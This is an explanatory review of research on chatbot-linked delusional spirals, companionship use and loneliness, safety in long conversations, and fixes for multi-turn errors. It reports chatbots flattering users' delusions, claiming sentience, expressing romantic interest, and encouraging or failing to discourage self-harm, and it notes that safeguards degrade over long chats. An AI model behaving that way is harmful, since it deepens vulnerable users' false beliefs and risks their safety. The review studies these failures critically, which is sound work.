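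One of these users discussed physics with a chatbot, which gave a wrong explanation. Based on this, the user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot flattered them for it. This resembles the invented algebra lesson, but we can't tell from the log alone whether the user would have reached a similar belief without the chatbot.

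### The 19 users

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers advertised a survey on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth. They sought volunteers for a study of how chatbots might unintentionally cause harm. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a support community for people who feel that AI has harmed them emotionally, and journalists referred some users. The researchers left out logs in other languages, files they couldn't parse, and logs with no sign of delusions.

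Nine of the logs involved invented scientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine involved the idea that the AI was sentient. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who described such experiences. Moore and colleagues report that many of the users whose logs they studied also gave interviews, and that these users' accounts matched the logs.

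Two users account for 48% of all the messages, while the smallest user log has 125. The median conversation has 14 messages and the longest has 5,067. The model is unknown for eight users. Where it is known, 81% of the messages come from chats with GPT-4o and 11.8% from chats with GPT-5. The results therefore mostly describe how GPT-4o, now more than two years old, behaved with a few very heavy users.

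### How reliable are the labels?

The researchers drew up 28 labels for things that users or chatbots might do, such as "the assistant implies or claims it is sentient". Google's Gemini 3 Flash then read each message with the three before it and scored how well each label fitted, from 0 to 10. On a test set of 560 messages, its decisions matched the majority view of three human raters 77.9% of the time. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.57 against the human majority. The humans, who also found these judgements difficult, scored 0.61 with one another.

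Half of the test messages were drawn from those the program had flagged, which makes it hard to apply the 77.9% to the full logs. In the other half, which the researchers drew at random, the human raters upheld only 19 of the program's 49 positive labels. Reliability also varied by label. The raters upheld 13 of 14 labels for the chatbot claiming sentience and 11 of 12 for it expressing romantic interest, but only 4 of 13 for it giving the user's ideas historic or cosmic importance and 3 of 9 for it summarizing the user's words. The true share of such summaries may therefore be well below the study's figure of 36.3%.

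### Romance, sentience and long conversations

The more reliable labels support one of the study's main findings. For every message, the researchers counted how many messages followed in the same conversation. They compared messages with and without a given label at the same relative position, such as halfway through. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot implied it was sentient, it continued for over 50% longer.

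Romance may have kept people talking, but long conversations may also have led to romance. The researchers leave both possibilities open, and their method can't distinguish between them. Halfway through a conversation, the number of messages left is half the total, so the comparison mostly shows which labels appear in long conversations. If romance had no effect on when people stopped, but only ever appeared after the first hundred messages, every romantic message would belong to an unusually long conversation, and romance would seem to prolong conversations.

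The analysis also doesn't adjust for differences between users. Someone in a romantic relationship with a chatbot may have long conversations with it about everything, which would produce the same association.

### Replies to people in crisis

Two researchers read all 81 messages that the program flagged as suicidal and confirmed that 69 expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Only three users sent five or more of them. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%.

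The study also reports that chatbots encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases, or about seven. That figure is doubtful because human raters upheld only three of ten such labels in the test set. For 82 messages about hurting other people, the program found encouragement in 33.3% of cases and discouragement in 16.7%. (One passage in the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently by confusing the two.) The raters upheld only three of ten labels for each of these categories too. The finding that chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in over 40% of cases is more reliable, because if the program applied the discouragement label too freely, the true failure rate would be even higher.

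### Four routes of influence

Largely the same team used the logs to study who was influencing whom. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues marked whether each message endorsed a delusion, meaning that its writer appeared to believe something impossible or wildly implausible. Users did so in 27,677 messages (15.3% of theirs) and chatbots in 59,822 (28.6%). The order of the messages is better evidence of who was leading than these totals, because a chatbot could endorse delusions more often than its user just by elaborating on every hint the user gave.

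The researchers' statistical model has four routes of influence: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the chatbot to its own later messages, and from the user to theirs. Each route has a strength β and a decay rate λ. It also has a running total z, which goes up when a delusional message arrives and shrinks with every message from the speaker being influenced:

zₜ = e^(−λ) × (zₜ₋₁ + uₜ),

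where uₜ is the number of delusional messages that have arrived on that route since the speaker's last message. The log-odds that the speaker's next message is delusional are a baseline plus β × z for each of the two routes that lead to that speaker. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 0.69 doubles the odds.) The half-life, ln 2/λ, is the number of the speaker's messages it takes for an influence to halve. If user and chatbot alternate, this is the same as the number of turns.

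The table shows the estimates for a typical user. The last four columns are calculated from these estimates and show how much a single delusional message multiplies the odds that later messages will be delusional.

| Route | Strength | Half-life | Next message | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.51 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
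| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.60 | 2.07 | 1.74 | 1.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.53 | 1.27 |

The effect is smaller than the strength of 5.68 suggests, because the formula applies one step of decay before the first reply. With no earlier delusional message, a chatbot has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion. One delusional message from the user raises this to 21%. One delusional message from the chatbot raises the user's chance of sending one from about 5% to 8%.

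### When the chatbot's effect overtakes the user's

The effect of the user on the chatbot starts higher and falls faster. The two effects are equal after k messages, where

5.68 × e^(−1.51k) = 1.25 × e^(−0.86k).

Solving for k gives ln(5.68/1.25) ÷ (1.51 − 0.86), or about 2.3, so the user's effect is still slightly larger at the second message but smaller from the third onwards.

Both effects are small by the third message, when the chatbot's earlier message raises the odds by 10% and the user's raises them by 6%. Over all later messages, one delusional message from the user adds a total of 1.61 to the chatbot's log-odds, while one from the chatbot adds 0.92 to the user's. Per message, the users therefore influenced the chatbots more than the chatbots influenced them, even in the long run.

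Mehta and colleagues nevertheless found that the accumulated influence of chatbots on users was higher on average, at 0.38 compared with 0.24 in the other direction, although the margins of error overlap. This is probably because the chatbots produced over twice as many delusional messages, which can outweigh the weaker influence of each one.

### A chatbot that follows its own lead

The chatbots' accumulated influence on themselves was the largest, averaging 1.09, compared with 0.39 for users' influence on themselves. For about a quarter of all chatbot messages, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages had raised the odds that the message would also be delusional more than sevenfold.

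Suppose a chatbot has endorsed a delusion in every message for a long time and the user then writes nothing delusional. According to the estimates for a typical user, the chatbot's next message still has an 81% chance of endorsing the delusion. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push has ended. But because the chance is below 100%, some messages will not endorse the delusion, which lowers the chance for the messages after them. Under these estimates, the chatbot's influence on itself would tend to fade, as a flywheel slows, unless something else renewed it.

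This is the pattern one would expect if chatbots build on their own errors when they reread them, as they did in the experiments with edited histories. The logs can't confirm that explanation, because other things that persist through a conversation could produce the same pattern. A user who spends fifty messages on faster-than-light travel will probably get a run of delusional replies even if the model's earlier replies have no effect on its later ones. One user regularly pasted in a text designed to restore the chatbot's mystical personality, which would also have made its replies similar. The labelling may add to the effect, since the program was also given the three preceding messages and could label a neutral message delusional because of them.

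### The test against a one-way model

To test whether the chatbots influenced the users at all, the researchers fitted a second model in which the chatbot can echo the user and itself, but its replies have no effect on the user's delusions. The full model, which includes that effect, fitted the logs better, and the difference was far too large to be chance (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom).

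With so much data, even a slight improvement can be highly statistically significant. Across the 180,921 user messages, the full model gave the actual label a probability about 0.8% higher, on average, than the one-way model did. A much bigger gain was unlikely, because most user messages contained no delusion and were easy to predict. Still, the test shows only that the chatbot's messages carry some information about what the user will write next.

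### Why prediction over time doesn't prove cause

This kind of evidence is called Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. One series "Granger-causes" another if adding its past to the other's own past improves predictions of the other's future. A cause must come before its effect, so the test can count against a causal claim. It can't prove one, because something can help to predict an event without causing it, as a falling barometer does with a storm.

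In the chat logs, the hidden cause could be the user's state of mind. For example, someone who hasn't slept for two days and is becoming manic might ask the chatbot for stories about cosmic destiny, and it might answer in grand terms. An hour later, they announce that they have been chosen. The chatbot's delusional messages came first and predict the user's, but the mania may have produced both the request and the announcement. The one-way model doesn't include a slowly changing state like this, so outperforming that model doesn't rule out a hidden cause.

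The labels also record what people wrote, not what they believed. Someone may hold a delusion for weeks and mention it only when a reply brings it up. The reply would then predict the next delusional message without having strengthened the belief. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run an experiment and that people's messages may not match their beliefs.

### Do chatbots cause delusions or only shape them?

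In 1919, a psychoanalyst described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Later patients believed that the radio or television was sending them messages. Some now feel that their phones are reading their thoughts, according to *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (2026), a research review. Few psychiatrists would say that radio caused the illness of patients who heard messages in it.

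Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, make the same argument about chatbots. They see "AI psychosis" as a familiar illness in which the delusions now involve a new technology. On this view, a person who becomes psychotic in 2026 may talk about sentient AI because AI is all around them, and might have talked about satellites forty years earlier. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026) points out that causation could also run the other way, since people who are already vulnerable may be drawn to intensive chatbot use, which could then make their condition worse.

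Carlbring and Andersson concede that the comparison with radio has a weak point. A radio broadcast is the same whatever the listener believes, while a chatbot responds to the belief and may supply new reasons for it. The theory of mutual reinforcement depends on this difference.

The newer *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) shows that the chatbot's contribution depends on the model, not only on what the user writes. The researchers took 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages from 18 users' logs and had newer models write the chatbot's replies. The original replies had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience, in 86.2% of cases. Every model tested did so less often, with rates ranging from 11.2% for GPT-5.4 mini to about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20.

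This comparison overstates the improvement, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When GPT-4o itself answered again, its rate was only 50.3%, which is a fairer baseline for newer models. The full-sized GPT-5.4 still did much better, at 15.6%. The models responded differently to the same messages, which suggests that the chatbots were not merely mirroring their users.

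Conversation length also mattered. For GPT-5.4, every hundred extra earlier messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how often the earlier replies had shown it. In the same tests, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages. But these experiments replay fixed user messages, so they can't show whether a more sensible reply would have changed anyone's beliefs.

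Clinical cases are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, summarise the first published case of new psychosis associated with a chatbot. The patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot, but had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which weakens the evidence against the chatbot. Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

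They also distinguish between chatbots that set off new symptoms in healthy people and chatbots that worsen existing ones. The logs are better suited to studying the second possibility, since they show how delusional talk continues once it has begun but contain little reliable information about the users' mental health beforehand. It seems more likely than not that some chatbots prolonged or elaborated some users' delusions, because the replies depended on the model and predicted what users wrote next. It is unknown whether those users would otherwise have stayed well.

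### How common are such spirals?

The researchers looked for people who had come to harm, so the 19 logs show that such conversations happen and what they look like in detail, but not what share of users have them. The study's percentages apply only within the sample. For example, users in the sample endorsed delusions in about 15% of their messages, but the figure would be lower if everyone else's messages were included.

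For the same reason, the logs can't show which kinds of conversation are risky. Every user in the study expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot. Suppose that one in 10,000 chatbot users comes to serious harm, and that everyone harmed had expressed such feelings. If half of all users express them, those users face a risk of one in 5,000, only twice the average. If just 1% do, their risk is one in 100. The logs fit both cases equally well, and only a comparison with ordinary users could show which is closer to the truth.

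The selection may exaggerate the influence that Mehta and colleagues measured. Someone who shrugged off a chatbot's endorsement of their odd idea had no reason to join a support group or donate their logs. People who changed their minds when a chatbot disagreed are probably missing too, and the model doesn't measure the effect of refusals or corrections.

Figures from AI companies cover far more people but measure something else. OpenAI has reported that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Augustin and colleagues calculate that, with 800 million weekly users, this is over half a million people. But some people become psychotic or manic every week whether or not they use a chatbot, so the figure isn't a count of delusions that ChatGPT caused. Augustin and colleagues also cite a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude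 that found severe distortion of reality in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The rate per person could be higher or lower, depending on how the cases are spread among users.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched medical records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee to estimate how often chatbots play a part in psychosis. This method doesn't rely on volunteers who blame a chatbot, but it misses people who never sought treatment and patients whose doctors didn't ask about AI.

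## What happens to people who use chatbots for companionship over weeks or months?

Some researchers examine people's medical records or chat logs after a crisis has already harmed them. Far more people talk to chatbots for company without such a crisis. To learn how this larger group fares, researchers follow ordinary users for months, or assign volunteers to chat daily and compare them with people who do something else.

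### How many people use chatbots for company?

Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for companionship range from 4% to 33%, largely because researchers ask different questions. The lowest is from Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which reports on a February survey of US adults. In that survey, 4% said they ever used a chatbot for companionship, and 10% used one for emotional support or advice. In Pew's breakdown by age, one in five adults under 30 sought emotional support from a chatbot.

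Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of US adults used AI for social, emotional and personal purposes. This included using AI for amusement or for advice about a friendship. In Pew's survey, 25% of adults used chatbots for fun or entertainment, so the broader definition may explain most of the gap.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure. In a representative sample of 2,028 UK adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of them used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, not products designed for companionship.

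Figures for teenagers vary even more. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. But TechCrunch's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* reports that 12% use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation.

Strong attachment seems much rarer. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That was about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users at the time.

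Many users feel that they benefit. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reported that, among people in the Elon survey who used AI for social or emotional purposes, 59% agreed that it gave them the support they needed and 31% considered it a friend. Verasight's *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026) reported that, in a poll of 496 US adults, 10% said chatbots had eased their loneliness, 5% said chatbots had made it worse, 45% had noticed no change, and 40% had never used one. But people can't easily tell how lonely they would have been without the chatbot, which is why trials need a comparison group.

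### Relief after a chat, loneliness after two weeks

According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions can reduce loneliness about as much as interacting with a person. This is some of the most favourable evidence, though Zhang and colleagues class the work among short-term studies.

A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia was less encouraging. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks: texting a fellow student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by about 9%, as reported in 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking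 to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, said the team had expected the chatbot to help about as much as the fellow student.

Both results could be right. A pleasant chat can cheer someone up for an hour and still leave them just as lonely two weeks later. The students who texted each other may also have gained an acquaintance on campus, which no chatbot could give them. The trial doesn't suggest that the chatbot did harm, since its users fared about as well as the students who kept a journal.

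Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also found no overall effect. They had 183 people spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, an AI companion, or playing word games. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships, though a trial of this size could easily miss a small effect.

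People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. This is a correlation within the Replika group, based on people's own impressions of the effect. The researchers also checked four weeks later who was still doing their daily task. The word games were more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), so people don't automatically form a habit of using an AI companion after three weeks.

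### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a chatbot that tries to form a relationship makes people more attached to it. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, and found a direction in its internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have feelings or showing a personal interest in the user. Adding this direction made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model more formal. They made five versions by varying the strength of this direction from −1 to +1, where 0 is the ordinary model.

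The 2,028 participants each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. But over the month, people with a warm version felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with a cold one, and at the end their desire to seek AI companionship in future was about 6 points higher. Among people who had only a single conversation, warmth made no detectable difference to that desire a month later.

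The warm versions also left people in a slightly better mood after a chat, by 2.5 points on average, although this benefit shrank with repetition. But after four weeks, warmth had made no difference to a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). The effect on loneliness and social connection was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals rule out a large average effect in either direction.

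The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. This doesn't necessarily mean that personal conversations did harm, because people who had them did about as well as those who had chatted only once, while those who discussed politics did somewhat better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that daily emotional conversations may take up time that people could spend on something more useful. This is uncertain because they didn't randomly assign people to the one-month and single-conversation groups.

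Attachment peaked at a warmth strength of 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 had a strength of about 0.28, so commercial chatbots may already be fairly close to the most attractive level.

Kirk and colleagues also report signs of dependence. Over the month, 23% of participants grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. That is below the 28% expected if the two trends were unrelated, since 68% of participants grew sadder and 41% liked the chatbot less. The comparison between versions is more informative. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. The pattern isn't a clinical diagnosis, and most people who showed it may have stopped thinking about the chatbot soon after the trial.

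### Do heavy users fare worse because of the chatbot?

Trials can assign people to a kind of chatbot, but they rarely control how long people use it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

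In the revised abstract of their paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The first version, from March 2025, had reported that people who used voice ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who used text. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and compulsive use. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day on it, and the heaviest user spent nearly 28.

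This association doesn't show that the extra minutes did harm. Suppose 20 of 100 participants go through a breakup in the second week, which raises their loneliness by 0.6 points on the trial's scale of 1 to 4. They then chat twice as much, which lowers it by 0.2 points. They finish 0.4 points lonelier than they began, while the others don't change. Heavier use would then be associated with greater loneliness even though the chatbot had helped. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that can't account for events during the trial.

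The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the groups over the four weeks, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Repeated surveys can at least show which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for social purposes predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict feeling less connected later, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

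These results hint at a loop in which lonely people turn to a chatbot and become lonelier. Only the first part is intuitive, and the second depends on which measure one trusts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* notes that the study was exploratory, and Dunn says only that chatbots can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness.

Zhang and colleagues studied heavier users. They surveyed 1,182 people who used Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters and other invented personas, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who had used the service intensively at the start tended to still do so, and they also used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves.

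How people used the service at the start didn't directly predict their later wellbeing. But people who used it heavily at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Users one standard deviation above average in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation less time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a tiny indirect effect, a drop in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations.

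The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing human company, but they measured chatbot use, in-person time and later wellbeing in the same survey. Something else, such as a recent move to a new city, could explain all three. The study also lost almost two-thirds of its sample, which could bias the result in either direction. Among those who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped using Character.AI.

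In another study from the same Stanford laboratory, people with small social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing (Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026). This too could partly reflect why people turn to a companion in the first place, but it is still a reason to look beyond averages. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, and the MIT Media Lab notes that only a small group had many emotional ones, even among heavy users. Averages would hardly show harm confined to so few people.

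### What carries over from one conversation to the next?

We can learn little from these studies about how errors build up within a conversation, because the assigned chats were short. Participants in the trial by Fang and colleagues sent or received roughly 11 messages a day, whereas some conversations in the 19 harmful logs ran to thousands of messages. The researchers also didn't check whether a chatbot's mistakes influenced its later replies. The studies are more useful for studying changes across separate conversations.

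| Study | Sample and length | Comparison | Change across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial described by UBC News | 296 students, 2 weeks | a human peer or a journal | no lasting benefit from the chatbot |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, 3 weeks | word games | no overall effect |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | other versions of ChatGPT | heavy users fared worse, cause unclear |
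| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, 4 weeks | warmer or colder versions, with or without memory | more attachment, no gain in health |
| Folk and Dunn | over 2,000 adults, 1 year | none assigned | use predicted loneliness on one of two measures |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 users, about 1 year | none assigned | heavy use persisted |

The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows the clearest build-up. After one week, people who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot 7 points more than those who discussed politics, and after four weeks the gap was 10 points. The gap in how comfortable they felt sharing personal information grew from 4 points to 9. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, but most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People also felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, so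 they were not simply growing closer to it.

After a month with a warm version, people were also about 5 points more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious and have feelings. A single conversation had no detectable effect. Most participants still didn't believe it at the end of the month, and the researchers measured the belief only then, so it isn't clear whether it grew steadily. The average shift in these ordinary users was small, but several people in the harmful logs became convinced of the same idea.

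Kirk and colleagues tested whether stored memory helps such changes accumulate. They gave the chatbot access to a participant's earlier chats in some cases and not in others. Participants rated the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with access and 33 without. Memory didn't make the chatbot more engaging or affect participants' emotional or social health, but it did make them see the chatbot as slightly more like a friend (by 3 points) and AI as slightly more conscious (by 5 points).

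A month of short chats gives a chatbot much less to remember than years of daily use. Memory can also change the model's replies in ways that a wellbeing survey wouldn't detect. For example, Jain and colleagues found that stored profiles increased uncritical agreement in some of the models they tested.

Memory can also protect people. Someone might mention suicidal thoughts in one chat and ask a seemingly harmless question about medication in the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in later chats. A separate model writes the summaries, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious risks. In OpenAI's tests with GPT-5.5 Instant, the measures improved the rate of safe responses across several conversations by 39% for suicide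 and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

The notes can be wrong. In OpenAI's evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could carry a misunderstanding into a new chat, although missing a real warning is probably the greater danger for a suicidal user.

### What OpenAI has measured in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, the company said, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might eventually give an answer that violates its safeguards.

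Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models had stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. It also tested how the updated GPT-5 responded to users who seemed too attached to it. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader judged that 97% of its responses met OpenAI's standards, up from 50% for the August version. Clinicians who compared it with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable answers, a smaller improvement. The clinicians agreed with one another in only 71% to 77% of cases across the three mental health topics, so any score depends partly on who grades the answers.

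In May 2026, OpenAI announced that new training had improved safe responses in long single conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI's August 2026 safety report, *GPT-5.6*, has more useful figures. OpenAI tested its models in long conversations with simulated users that adapted to the replies, then counted how many of the models' messages complied with its policies. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the failure rates are higher than in ordinary use.

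| Topic | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 96.5% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

On self-harm, the share of messages that broke the rules fell from 16.1% to 3.3% with the June update, then rose to 9.9% in the next model. OpenAI calls the increase a statistically significant regression, but says it saw no such increase when it tried the model with real users and would investigate the discrepancy. The smaller drop in emotional reliance was not significant.

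These scores don't show whether replies get worse as a conversation goes on. If 10% of messages fail, each 20-reply conversation might contain two failures at random points, or 18 good replies followed by two bad ones. Only the second pattern would match the breakdown that OpenAI described in 2025. The scores also measure the quality of the model's messages, not whether a real user would become less attached after reading them.

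OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did significantly better on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger isn't clear from any single message. To respond safely, a model has to connect what a user says now with what they said many messages earlier.

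## What reduces the damage?

Remedies can act on the model's training, its context, or the product and people's habits. OpenAI retrained its models to handle long conversations more safely. Developers can also change the text a model reads, and users can start a new chat.

### Repeating the task and starting again

In a sharded conversation, the simplest remedy is for the user to repeat earlier information, which Laban and colleagues tested in two ways. With repetition, the user restates all the earlier pieces of the task whenever they add a new one. With a recap, the conversation runs as usual, but if it fails, the user says that the earlier answers were wrong, lists all the pieces and asks for one more attempt. The table shows average scores on the four tasks whose answers are marked right or wrong.

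| Model | One-shot | All pieces in one list | Sharded | With repetition | With a recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Repetition recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o, while the recap recovered 44% and 52%. The recap has an unfair advantage, because the simulated user knows that the answers were wrong and gives the model an extra attempt. Even with this advantage, the models scored 14 to 18 points lower after the recap than when the list came at the start of the conversation, probably because the failed attempts were still in the context.

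Repetition makes the user's messages longer. A user who gives five pieces of information of equal length, and repeats the earlier ones each time, sends 15 pieces' worth of text instead of five. This matters little for short facts, especially if software adds them automatically. Warning the model adds even less text, but when Laban and colleagues told GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask questions, its average score rose by only one point. Its score rose seven points on code and fell six on tool commands.

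Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one with all their requirements in a single message. Users can ask the model in the old conversation to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and paste the result into the new one. Models scored high when they received all the requirements in a single list, which supports this advice, but the researchers didn't test it with people, who would first have to notice that something was wrong.

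Starting a new chat also doesn't remove errors that the user has adopted. In the algebra lesson, a faithful summary of the student's messages would carry the false rule into the new chat.

### Rewriting the request

The mediator of Liu and colleagues does something similar without waiting for the user to notice a problem. It works in three steps:

1. For each type of task, the researchers take five examples that a model failed in a sharded conversation but solved in the one-shot setting.
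2. A language model compares each failed conversation with the successful request and writes general rules. One rule is to assume that users are dissatisfied with a solution unless they have explicitly approved it. Another is to use only facts that came from the user.
3. In later conversations, the mediator follows these rules to turn the transcript into one complete request, which the assistant then answers.

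This method recovered 57% to 62% of the loss for the three models tested. GPT-5.2's score, for example, rose from 48.5 to 72.6, compared with about 91 in the one-shot setting. The gains were largest on tool commands, at 40 to 46 points, and smallest in maths, at 8 to 13. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's average by only one point, perhaps because it preserved the assistant's wrong assumptions along with the user's facts.

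The mediator requires a second model to read the conversation and write a new request before each reply. Giving the mediator the raw examples instead of the short rules used 3.6 times as many tokens for similar accuracy. A bigger concern is that the mediator may misread the user, who never sees the rewritten request. A product could ask the user to approve the request, though this would slow the conversation. The simulated users all behaved similarly, so the rules might work less well with real people.

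### Finding the turn that went wrong

Deleting all of a model's past replies removes good work along with the mistakes. When Li and colleagues tried this, it fixed about half of the failed conversations but caused about one in seven of the successful ones to fail.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a more selective method called Loci. In the paper's example, a user wants a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite. The user later rejects the assistant's suggestion, but the assistant cannot tell from the rejection which recorded requirement is wrong.

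Loci gives each remaining flight a weight. For each requirement the flight meets, Loci multiplies the weight by ρ, the assumed probability that the assistant recorded a requirement correctly. For each requirement the flight breaks, it multiplies the weight by (1 − ρ)q, where q measures how likely that particular misreading is. The probability that a requirement is wrong is the total weight of the flights that break it divided by the total weight of all remaining flights.

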